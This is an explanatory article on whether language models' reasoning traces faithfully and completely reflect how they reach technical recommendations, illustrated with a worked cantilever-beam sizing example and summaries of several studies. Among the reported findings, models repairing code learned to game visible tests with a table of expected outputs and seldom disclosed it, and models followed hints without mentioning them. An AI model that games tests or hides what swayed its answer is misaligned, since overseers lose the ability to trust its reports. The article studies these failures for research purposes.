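# Faithfulness and completeness of language model reasoning in technical advice

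## What is a reasoning trace, and what would make it faithful and complete?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate steps before its final reply. If an engineer asks it to size a bracket, diagnose a pump that keeps tripping or choose between two pipe materials, it will usually work through the problem in text before recommending anything. The full text of those steps is the model's raw trace, which researchers also call the chain of thought.

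A raw trace looks much like the working on an engineer's calculation sheet, but it may not be a faithful or complete account of the reasons for the recommendation. The written steps may have had little to do with the recommendation, or they may have produced it but leave out something it depends on. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. It found that 21.7% of them based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the trace is an account of the model's internal computation.

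### How a model produces a trace and then a reply

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token requires one pass through the network, and every pass does a fixed amount of sequential work. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that many problems need a number of steps that depends on the problem, and a single pass cannot add steps when a problem needs more. If the model writes down a partial result, later passes can read it and continue from there. Most current language models are transformers, and the paper cites a theoretical result that an idealised transformer can simulate any computation of t(n) steps if it is allowed to generate t(n) tokens on an input of length n.

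The trace can therefore be part of the computation. A model that writes "M = 1,000 N·m" for a bending moment can use that line to calculate a stress ten lines later, but it may not. The model may already hold the answer, perhaps because its training data contained many similar problems, in which case the written steps may have little influence on what follows.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, Claude models write out reasoning in which they restate the question, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that do not hold up. They then draw on this text to produce the final answer. Claude can also reason between calls to outside tools such as a search engine. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Reasoning models*, the reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. In one sample record on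 that page, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens that the model generated are reasoning.

### Raw trace, reasoning summary and stated reasons

Most of that text never reaches the person who asked the question. No setting in Anthropic's API returns the raw trace. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, but the company's recent models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI's API also omits the raw reasoning of its hosted models, though the company has offered summaries on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which "thought summaries" condense the model's raw thoughts. A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the raw trace that a provider shows in its place.

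Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read its whole reasoning trace. For example, OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on a response format that covers reasoning output as well as conversation. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the raw trace arrives in an "analysis" channel, separate from the "final" channel that carries the reply. This access is one reason to expect researchers to favour open models when they study traces.

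The reply may also contain stated reasons, which are the derivation or justification that the model gives in the reply itself. One of Anthropic's examples asks Claude for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The summary works through Euclid's algorithm in a few lines of division that end in 21, and the reply then starts over with a heading and a sentence introducing the same algorithm. The developer receives two derivations, and neither is the raw trace. A sample from OpenAI asks for the capital of France. The summary is a paragraph about keeping the answer brief and perhaps adding a hint of the city's charm, while the reply is six words long and contains no stated reasons.

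These distinctions matter because a result about stated reasons may not apply to raw traces. Some papers use one term for both. For example, *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-explanations" to mean both the explanations a model gives for its output and the intermediate reasoning it writes on the way.

### What an engineering recommendation contains

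To judge whether an account of a recommendation is complete, one must first know what it should cover. In an invented example, a steel bar sticks out horizontally from a wall as a cantilever and carries a load of 2 kN at its free end, 0.5 m from the wall. The allowable bending stress is 150 MPa, the steel's elastic modulus E is 210 GPa, and the free end may sink by at most 2.5 mm. The task is to recommend a rectangular bar that meets both the stress limit and the sinking limit.

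Those figures are the givens. The recommendation also rests on assumptions that the task does not spell out: the wall holds the bar rigidly, the load is steady, the bar stands on its narrow edge, and its own weight is small enough to ignore. (It adds about 1% to the bending moment.) Then come the governing checks, the calculations that decide whether a bar is acceptable. For a bar of width b and height h, with load F and length L, standard beam theory gives:

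- bending moment at the wall: M = F × L = 2,000 N × 0.5 m = 1,000 N·m
- maximum bending stress: σ = M / Z, where Z = b × h² / 6
- deflection of the free end: δ = F × L³ / (3 × E × I), where I = b × h³ / 12

For a bar 20 mm wide and 45 mm high, Z is 6,750 mm³, so the stress is 1,000,000 N·mm / 6,750 mm³, or 148 MPa, which is just under the limit. I is 151,875 mm⁴, so the deflection is 2.61 mm, which is just over its limit. With a height of 50 mm, both are within their limits.

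| Bar (width × height) | Stress (limit 150 MPa) | Deflection (limit 2.5 mm) | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 45 mm | 148 MPa | 2.61 mm | No |
| 20 × 50 mm | 120 MPa | 1.90 mm | Yes |
| 15 × 60 mm | 111 MPa | 1.47 mm | Yes |

At a width of 20 mm, the bar must be at least 44.7 mm high to meet the stress limit and at least 45.7 mm high to meet the deflection limit. The 45 mm bar meets the stress limit but not the deflection limit, so someone who checks only stress will accept it and see no sign of a problem.

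After the checks, the trace includes the choice, say the 20 × 50 mm bar, and the conditions under which it holds. Some of these conditions are tight. If the load rises above 2.5 kN, the stress exceeds the limit. If an installer lays the same bar flat, 50 mm wide and 20 mm high, the stress rises to 300 MPa and the end sinks by nearly 12 mm. If the wall bracket rotates by only 0.07 of a degree, the free end sinks about 0.6 mm further, which uses up the whole deflection margin. Each of these is a contextual dependency, meaning a fact about the site, system, load, standard or user that would change the recommendation if it changed.

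### Five properties of written reasoning

Whether a reasoning trace matches what the model did is a separate question from whether it accounts for the beam adequately. Mixing up the two questions causes much confusion.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning describes what produced the model's answer. Nwadike and colleagues define a faithful trace as one that reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. From this definition they derive a test, in which a researcher changes a step that ought to affect the solution and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose a researcher edits the trace for the 20 × 50 mm bar so that the bending moment reads 2,000 N·m, then lets the model continue. The stress should now come out at 240 MPa, and the model should pick a larger bar. If it still recommends the 20 × 50 mm bar, the line about the bending moment is weak evidence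 of how the model reached its answer.

The written reasoning is complete when it names every factor that materially influenced the model's answer. Such a factor might be a calculation, a remark in the user's message, or a habit picked up in training.

Written reasoning has good dependency coverage when it names every condition the recommendation depends on in the real task, whether or not the model considered it. These conditions include the deflection limit and the stiffness of the wall bracket. If a model never took the bracket into account, its trace can be complete without mentioning it, because the bracket played no part in producing the answer, but the coverage is still poor. An engineer who wants to know what could go wrong with the bar needs coverage, and even a perfectly accurate record of the model's thinking would not supply it.

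Validity means that the engineering is correct, regardless of how the model reached its answer. Nwadike and colleagues call a trace valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the field and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They prefer mechanical checks to a judge's impression, which suits beam calculations because anyone can recompute each line. A trace can be faithful but invalid. Suppose a model divides the bending moment by b × h² / 4, the formula for the plastic section modulus, when this stress check requires b × h² / 6. It then finds a stress of 99 MPa in the 20 × 45 mm bar and reports a comfortable margin. If the model did rely on that figure, the trace accurately describes its incorrect reasoning.

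Plausibility is how convincing a reader finds the text, so it depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues give a medical example, in which technical vocabulary may persuade a lay reader but a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning. In the beam example, a reader who has never heard of the plastic section modulus may find the formula and the safe result convincing, while a structural engineer would probably question the 4. We can therefore learn little about how a specialist would react from studies that collect ratings without asking who the raters are.

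### Four requirements for a faithful account

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it is a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, meaning a simplified description that keeps the parts that mattered and gets the relations between them right. It need not describe every operation in the network. They list four requirements for such an explanation: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

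Causal relevance applies to individual steps. If negating a statement in the trace leaves the answer unchanged, the statement was irrelevant and does not belong in the explanation. In the beam trace, this means changing "1.90 mm, within the limit" to "1.90 mm, over the limit". If the model still recommends the same bar, it was not using its deflection check.

Causal dependence requires the conclusion to depend on the reasoning given for it. Steps can be logically correct but unrelated to the factors that led to the answer, as when a person rationalises a decision after making it. In one illustration, a question about a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm includes a false hint that the sides sum to 32 cm. The model works through Pythagoras as usual, but its last line gives 32, copied from the hint, instead of 30. Because the model never mentions the hint, a reader sees only a derivation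 that ends in an arithmetic slip.

Here, as above, a complete account is roughly one that discloses all the critical causes of the conclusion. Barez and colleagues caution against applying this too strictly, since a trace that does not map one-to-one onto the internal computation can still be informative. They count completeness as part of faithfulness, but a separate term is useful for describing a trace in which every line helped produce the answer but which still omits a critical cause.

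Soundness requires the written reasoning to follow the appropriate standards of correct reasoning, such as logical correctness or accordance with legal constraints. Barez and colleagues say that this is "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly, and a faithful account of that reasoning has to include the errors. Yet in the next paragraph they call the four requirements "jointly necessary", which is hard to reconcile with the first statement. They most likely mean that soundness belongs to the kind of account they hope models will give, one people can learn from, while causal relevance, causal dependence and completeness determine whether an account matches the computation.

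Soundness is close to validity in content, but it is a requirement on the written account and does not guarantee that the design works. A derivation that covers only the stress in the 20 × 45 mm bar can be logically correct throughout even though the bar sags too far. One could argue that this derivation is unsound because the appropriate standards for a design calculation include running every check the brief asks for. The definition does not settle whether they do.

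The requirements can fail separately. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 cm and then, without comment, uses the correct value, 13 cm, in the next step. The equivalent in the beam example would be a trace where Z is written as 7,650 mm³, with two digits transposed, and the stress is then given as 148 MPa. That value of Z would give 131 MPa, so the 148 must have come from somewhere else. By their analysis, this kind of error breaches causal relevance, completeness and soundness. Causal dependence may still hold, because the faulty step can still serve as scaffolding for the conclusion.

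A different failure affects only completeness. Researchers who examined the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 found that it combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying digits. Barez and colleagues classify this as chain of thought, but the model gave the explanation after answering, so strictly it concerns stated reasons. A careful reader cannot detect this kind of failure from the text, unlike the transposed digits in the beam trace.

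### Two cases on the same beam

In Case A, a model receives the beam task and checks only stress. In its raw trace, the model gives the bending moment as 1,000 N·m, the section modulus as 6,750 mm³ and the stress as 148 MPa, notes that this is below 150 MPa, and recommends the 20 × 45 mm bar. If a researcher edits each line in turn and finds that the recommendation changes as it should, and that nothing else in the input influences it, the trace is faithful and complete. Its dependency coverage is still poor, because it omits the deflection limit, which the bar exceeds by 0.11 mm.

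Whether the trace is valid depends on its conclusion. The arithmetic is all correct, and it shows that the bar meets the stress limit. It does not show that the bar meets the brief, because half of the brief was never checked. A trace can therefore lack necessary steps even when every step in it is correct. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can be wrong and still explain faithfully how it went wrong, and Case A fits this description. The faithful trace has some use here, because it shows exactly where the model stopped, so a reviewer who knows that bars bend as well as break can find the mistake in seconds.

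In Case B, the user pastes in a line from a stock list showing that 20 × 50 mm bar is on the shelf. The model recommends the 20 × 50 mm bar when that line is present, but without it recommends the 15 × 60 mm bar, which is stiffer and 10% lighter. The raw trace contains the two checks, 120 MPa against 150 and 1.90 mm against 2.5, and then the recommendation, but does not mention the stock list.

The formulas and arithmetic in that trace are correct, the conclusion follows, and the trace covers both limits in the brief, which is all the task required. But it is an incomplete account of how the model chose the bar. The two checks show that the 20 × 50 mm bar is acceptable, but the 15 × 60 mm bar passes them too, so they don't explain why the model chose one over the other. The model's choice depended on the stock list, which the trace omits. Researchers disagree about whether such an omission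 makes a trace unfaithful or merely incomplete. If the model would have rejected a bar that failed either check, the checks did contribute to the answer, and the trace describes part of what happened.

| | Case A: stress check only | Case B: unmentioned stock list |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | High, if the edits change the answer as expected | Partial: the checks had an effect, and so did the stock list |
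| Completeness | Complete | Incomplete |
| Dependency coverage | Poor: no deflection limit | Good for the task as given |
| Validity | Arithmetic correct; "meets the brief" does not follow | Valid |
| Plausibility | High for a reader who forgets deflection | High for almost any reader |
| Recommended bar | Fails the deflection limit | Meets both limits |

The verdict on dependency coverage in Case B depends on how the task is worded. If the customer had asked for a bar that the workshop could cut the same day, availability would be a condition of the recommendation, and the same trace would also fail on dependency coverage. The wording doesn't affect completeness, because the stock list influenced the model either way.

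The two faults also have to be found in different ways. An engineer can find the missing deflection check in Case A by comparing the trace with the brief. Reading the trace will not reveal the part that the stock list played in Case B, so someone has to remove that line, run the question again and see whether the recommendation changes. They should preferably do this several times, because identical inputs can produce different outputs. For this reason, Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against treating a single run as definitive evidence.

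Although the bar in Case B is perfectly good, the account becomes a problem when someone relies on it beyond this one bar. Barez and colleagues point out that completeness allows a reader to use the written reasoning to predict what a model will do. An engineer who has read only the two checks will expect the same recommendation next month, when the shelf is empty, and will not know that a supplier's leaflet pasted into the question might influence the choice in the same way.

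A harder objection is that people's explanations are no better. A designer who picks the 20 × 50 mm bar because it is on the shelf might well write down only the two checks. Barez and colleagues consider this comparison but keep the stricter standard for models, for three reasons. First, they argue, people in critical work can face licensing and cross-examination against documents, whereas readers often accept a trace without any such check. Second, training can lead a model, by design or by accident, to pursue an objective that it never writes down. Third, researchers may inspect a model's internals, while nobody may freely inspect a person's thoughts, so making the model's account match its computation is at least a feasible technical aim.

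How much an engineer needs a faithful trace depends on what other evidence they have. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That claim seems too strong for the beam example, since anyone can redo both checks in a few minutes and the 20 × 50 mm bar will carry the load however the model arrived at it. The claim is more persuasive for a recommendation the engineer cannot recompute, such as the diagnosis of an intermittent fault, where the model's explanation may be most of the evidence they have.

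## Does the answer depend on the written steps?

Some experiments alter the written steps, keep the question the same and compare the answers. For example, an experimenter can change the bending moment in a trace and check whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the model can use the steps it has written. There are several possible explanations for an unchanged answer, and much of the later research tries to narrow them down.

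### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the steps

Lanham, Chen and colleagues devised four of these experiments in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant and prompted it to think step by step before choosing an option. The assistant predates today's reasoning models, so they altered reasoning it wrote in response to the prompt rather than a raw trace. This reasoning averaged four sentences.

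In the simplest experiment, researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the reasoning may be post-hoc, meaning the model wrote it after reaching its conclusion.

In another experiment, a second model rewrote one sentence of the assistant's reasoning to contain an error, and the assistant continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, which makes 7.2% of the population. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the assistant used the altered figure to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and incorrectly chose 4.67%.

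The other two experiments tested whether the written steps help in ways a reader cannot see. If the choice of words carried hidden information that the model used, rewording the steps should make its answers worse. Lanham and colleagues had another model paraphrase the steps without seeing the question, and accuracy barely changed. If the steps helped only by giving the network more passes in which to compute, a row of dots in their place should help as much. The dots did not improve accuracy, but this was tested on only one model, which had not been trained to use them.

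How much the answer depended on the written steps varied greatly by task. The steps changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. This dependence had little to do with how much the steps improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, writing out the steps raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the steps more than they did in any other task except algebra.

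The effect of the written steps also depended on model size. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing out steps more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, answers depended least on the steps when the model was larger or the sum was easier. A capable model may therefore write out steps it doesn't need when answering a routine sizing question.

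An unchanged answer is hard to interpret. In the beam example, if the model keeps the 20 × 50 mm bar after an edit to the bending moment in its working, it may have chosen that bar before writing anything. It may also have recalculated the moment from the load and length, which are still in the question, or chosen the bar by deflection alone, without using the stress check. Lanham and colleagues point out that even post-hoc working is not necessarily unfaithful, because a description written after the fact can still be accurate.

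Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* that planting a mistake in the written steps may lead the model to follow the text instead of whatever it would otherwise have used. A changed answer would then show that the text can steer the answer, but not that it did so in the original run.

### Planting a flawed argument in the raw trace

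Han, Lee and Do (2026) extended the planted-mistake test to reasoning models in *RFEval*. They assembled 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, mathematics and legal decisions. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a specific wrong answer.

A model first answers the problem normally. Han and colleagues then run it again with the flawed argument placed directly after the tag that opens its raw trace, so that the argument looks like the start of the model's own thinking. The model continues from there. For both runs, they use o3 to identify which answer the trace, any explanation in the reply and the final answer each support. They call this the part's stance, and they count only the cases in which the planted argument opposes the stance of the original trace.

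The score combines two conditions. An output is stance-consistent (χ = 1) if each part supports the same answer as the text before it, or else identifies the error that justifies a change. The planted argument has causal influence (κ = 1) if the stance of either the trace or the final answer differs between the runs. With o for the normal output and o′ for the output after planting:

- RF(o, o′) = 1 if χ(o) = 1, χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1; otherwise RF = 0

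Suppose a model originally recommends the 20 × 50 mm bar, and the planted argument is that the 20 × 45 mm bar will do because its stress is 148 MPa. The argument leaves out deflection.

| How the trace continues | Bar in the reply | Consistent (χ) | Influence (κ) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the argument | 20 × 45 mm | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Accepts the argument | 20 × 50 mm, with no reason for the switch | No | Yes | 0 |
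| Drops the argument without comment and supports the 20 × 50 mm bar | 20 × 50 mm | No | No | 0 |
| Points out the missing deflection check and supports the 20 × 50 mm bar | 20 × 50 mm | Yes | No | 0 |

An engineer would want the behaviour in the bottom row, but it scores 0 under the formula because neither stance changes. The only behaviour here that scores 1 results in a bar that sags too far. The score therefore doesn't show which model gives better advice.

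Across twelve models with downloadable weights, 49.7% of the outputs failed. Most of the failures were inconsistencies after planting, as in the two middle rows, so the quirk in the formula probably explains only a minority of the failures. The best model, Qwen3-32B, passed 73% of the time, and the worst, Magistral-Small, passed 26% of the time. OpenAI's gpt-oss models often departed from the planted argument as soon as they began writing, while the Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models more often gave a reply that departed from their trace.

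Pass rates were lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for legal decisions (70%). Han and colleagues suggest that in mathematics a model has to repair an error to finish the problem and often does so silently, whereas a legal argument can be defended from several sides. Engineering calculation looks more like mathematics in this respect. Han and colleagues also found almost no relation between accuracy and faithfulness after controlling for differences between models and tasks (r = 0.09). In two model families, adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning lowered the pass rate, from 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other.

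This method mostly doesn't work on commercial models. Their providers use safeguards, such as signature checks, that hinder editing of the trace. When Han and colleagues instead supplied the flawed argument through the conversation, the models often attributed it to the user.

### Erasing a step from the model's weights

Editing the written steps does not remove information stored in the model's parameters. If someone deletes the line giving steel's elastic modulus as 210 GPa, the model can still produce the figure. Tutek and colleagues therefore tried to erase the content of a step from the parameters.

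They had four small models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, write out steps for multiple-choice questions. These were not reasoning models, so here too the models wrote steps because a prompt asked for them. They split the steps into sentences and, for each sentence, briefly trained a fresh copy of the model to assign that sentence a lower probability. The training adjusted only a part of the network that earlier research had linked to stored facts, and targeted only content words such as nouns, verbs and numbers. They then asked the altered model the question again, this time with no written steps.

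Two scores come out of the procedure:

- ff_hard = 1 if erasing at least one step changes the answer; otherwise 0
- ff_soft for one step = (probability of the original answer before erasing) − (its probability after erasing)

If the original answer has a probability of 0.80 before erasing and 0.35 afterwards, that step scores 0.45.

Erasing a step this way could damage the model more broadly, so they tested the altered copies on other questions. On 20 held-out questions from the same set, at least 94.8% of the answers stayed the same on average, and scores on a broad knowledge test moved by no more than 0.3 points. Erasing a step changed the answer in 22% to 71% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations they tried, it changed the answer more often than planting a mistake did, which suggests that editing the text alone can underestimate how closely the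 steps relate to the answer.

When the answer stays the same, the researchers again see three possibilities: the erasure didn't remove what it was meant to, the model had another valid route to the answer, or the written steps were unfaithful. They therefore treat the result as a lower bound on faithfulness. The test can also overstate faithfulness, because a ten-step trace counts as faithful if erasing just one step changes the answer.

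A more serious limitation for engineering is that the method applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without written steps. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) states the same restriction when it uses the test. This excludes every problem the model can solve only by writing out the calculation. Tutek and colleagues also avoided arithmetic because facts are easier to erase. The method could show whether a recommendation depended on a remembered property of steel, but it can yet reveal little about the beam calculation itself.

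### From prompt to answer through the trace

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat faithfulness as a question of route. Call the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt affects the answer should reach it through the trace (P → C → A), with no shortcut from P to A. They derive three requirements:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so a reader of the trace alone could tell what the answer will be.
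- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. I is mutual information, so once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so altering the trace alters the answer.

Case B, in which the stock list influenced the choice of bar, illustrates the formulas. If the trace stops after the two checks, which both bars pass, a reader might give each bar a 50% chance of being chosen, for an entropy of 1 bit. At 95% for one bar and 5% for the other, the entropy would be 0.29 bits.

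For completeness, Jia and colleagues compare the model's answer probabilities when it can see both prompt and trace with those when they block its access to the prompt:

- KL-DE = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the model gives the 20 × 50 mm bar a probability of 90% with access to the stock list and 50% without it, KL-DE is 0.53 bits, which is a sign of the shortcut. The corresponding measure of necessity, KL-Nec, is calculated by blocking access to the written steps while keeping the prompt available.

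A trace can meet this definition of completeness without naming every influence on the answer. If the trace in Case B continues with "use the 20 × 50 mm bar", the trace alone determines the answer. I(P; A | C) then falls to zero, so the trace counts as complete even though it never mentions the stock list.

The researchers also use gradients, which measure how strongly the answer responds to a tiny change in each token. Grad-DE is the share of this sensitivity that comes from the prompt, and Grad-Nec is the share that comes from the trace. To check their measures, they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. In line with these rates, the entropy and gradient measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but KL-Nec ranked it as less faithful. The check is weak because a measure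 could rank two models correctly by luck.

Their training experiments are more informative. To discourage the shortcut, they kept the usual reward for correct answers but changed how the model learns from it. In the version that worked most consistently, called CoT Gradient, only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the weight updates. A second version blocks the path from prompt to answer entirely during the update, a third blocks it only for the learning signal, and a fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt.

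One experiment used arithmetic problems with a hint that was correct 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed the hint but seldom mentioned it in its trace. With all four alternative training methods, it mentioned the hint much more often. In another experiment, models repaired faulty code and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. Under every method, they learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs, and passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the models almost never disclosed the table in their traces. After training with CoT Gradient or two of the other methods, they disclosed it far more often but still cheated.

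In a final experiment, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints, then inserted wrong hints at test time. The model trained with CoT Gradient followed these hints about as often as the ordinary one, but when it did follow one, its trace showed the hint's influence at least implicitly about 90% of the time. This helps someone checking advice only if they read the trace and recognise the influence as a problem.

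*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) applies a similar analysis between steps. It identifies the smallest set of earlier steps from which each step follows (its support), then measures how much the model also drew on the rest of the preceding text. For example, the deflection of the beam follows from F, L, E and I. If the stress figure also influences the deflection the model writes, the model is using information that the steps do not present as support. The unfaithful share is D₁ / D, where D is all the information, in bits, that the model took from earlier steps and D₁ is the part from outside the support. Liu and colleagues found that answers with more dependence on steps outside the support were also more uncertain, but not reliably more wrong.

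### Writing on after the answer is settled

The experiments so far have mostly produced one result for a whole trace. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead examined traces step by step, to see whether the answer forms inside the network at the same point as it appears in the text. They tested nine open models, including both ordinary chat models and reasoning models, on seven sets of reasoning problems.

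At the end of each step, they used a technique called the logit lens to convert the network's internal state into word probabilities. They counted the model as committed when the correct answer's probability was above 0.3, and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text yet. Agreement is the share of steps on which the two match. In a ten-step trace where the model is committed from step 3 but writes the answer at step 8, steps 3 to 7 disagree and the score is 0.5.

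Average agreement was 61.9%. It depended more on the problems than on the model, and ranged from 4% for one model on a planning task to over 90% for others on logic and general knowledge. In 58.0% of 168,302 mismatches, the model had apparently settled on an answer but kept writing steps that barely changed that answer's probability. The researchers call this kind of writing "performative".

A low score does not by itself mean the reasoning is bad. Engineers often guess a bar size from experience and then run the checks, and they would also score low. The checks are still useful if a failed one would change the choice. Li and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the text of the steps written after the model had committed to an answer. Final accuracy barely changed (−0.002, p = 0.78), so on average those steps did not act as real checks.

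The measure tracks commitment only to the correct answer, so it can miss a model that settles early on a wrong one. Agreement tended to be lowest where written steps improved accuracy most, so a trace can help a model reach the answer without accurately showing when the model reached it.

### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps without editing any text. They stop a trace just before a step, let the model finish 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. They do the same just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

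- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the chance of reaching the original answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is the chance after adding step a. In one geometry problem, the model made two remarks that look equally important on the page. It first said that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark changed nothing. The second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to about 94%, or from roughly 26 completions out of 50 to 47. The advantage of that step, Q(s, a) − V(s), was 0.42.

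Most of this work used Qwen3 models with thinking mode off, so the steps were part of the visible reply, though one model also ran with thinking on. Du and colleagues then asked other language models to identify the steps that mattered. The more capable of these models beat a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that noise in the data allowed. A model trained for this task did fairly well on wrong answers and poorly on correct ones.

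With thinking mode turned on in the smallest model, 61% of responses were likely to end correctly from the first step, up from 24% with it off. Like the early commitment that Li and colleagues found, this suggests that the model had effectively solved many of the problems before it wrote much.

A calculation can be necessary and still have a low advantage. Nearly every attempt at the beam task would work out M = 1,000 N·m at some point, so a trace that has just done so is no more likely to succeed than one that is about to. The line would score close to zero, although the stress check depends on it.

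People also have trouble identifying which steps an answer depends on. Tutek and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how well individual steps supported the model's answer. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of erasing those steps, and at 0.27 after the researchers excluded steps whose removal had made the answer more likely. Imprecise erasure may explain some of the mismatch, but it is large enough that readers can't rely on their own sense of which step is key.

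For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labeled traces as faithful or unfaithful by looking for signs such as skipped steps and selective explanation. They judged 185 of the 790 traces with correct answers unfaithful, and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers faithful. The experts agreed closely with each other, but they saw only the text and not the process behind it, so they could have judged a trace faithful when it omitted an influence without leaving a visible gap.

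### When an explanation predicts what the model will do

Barez and colleagues expected that a complete account would let readers predict a model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether real explanations do this. They mainly studied stated reasons, but report reaching the same conclusion with reasoning traces.

A model receives, say, a patient's profile, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the profile, the answer and a similar profile that differs in one or two features. It guesses how the first model will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it. The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

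- NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right in 70 of 100 cases without explanations and 79 with them, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, and NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. A value of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative value would mean that the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. They improved raw accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them, not just general remarks about the topic.

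Even for the best models, about two thirds of the predictor's mistakes remained, and roughly 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

These results are compatible with the failures above because an explanation can help people predict a model's answers without causing those answers. Mayne and colleagues varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. An explanation that comes afterwards cannot have caused the answer, but it can still describe the model's criteria correctly. If a model recommends a bar and then explains that deflection was the tighter limit, an engineer may correctly expect it to recommend a deeper bar for a longer span.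 Editing that explanation would not change the original recommendation, because the model had already made it.

Conversely, an answer can depend on the written steps when those steps don't explain the model's choices. In a trace for the 20 × 50 mm bar, each figure may feed into the next, and editing any of them may change the answer, without the trace including the reason the model started from a width of 20 mm. A reader could follow the whole calculation and still be unable to predict which bar the model would choose if the supplier offered other widths. Someone who plans to correct a wrong load in the trace and have the model continue needs the answer to depend on the steps. If they want to know how the model will treat the next bracket, they need an explanation that lets them predict its choices. A test of one property is weak evidence about the other.

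## Do models say what swayed their answer, and is silence unfaithful?

In Case B, a line from a stock list changed which bar the model recommended, but the trace did not mention the list. Researchers create such situations deliberately by adding a piece of information to the input, called a cue or, in many papers, a hint. They then check whether the cue affects the model's answer and whether the output mentions that effect.

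Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written steps never mentioned the ordering and instead gave reasons for the chosen option.

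### How a cue test works

Most versions follow the same procedure:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, usually a wrong one.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the one the cue points to.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the cue.

The acknowledgement rate is the share of written reasoning that mentions the cue, among answers the cue appears to have swayed. For example, suppose a test uses four-option questions about bar sizes, and 60 answers move to the cued option. If the written reasoning for 24 of those answers mentions the cue, the rate is 24 / 60, or 40%.

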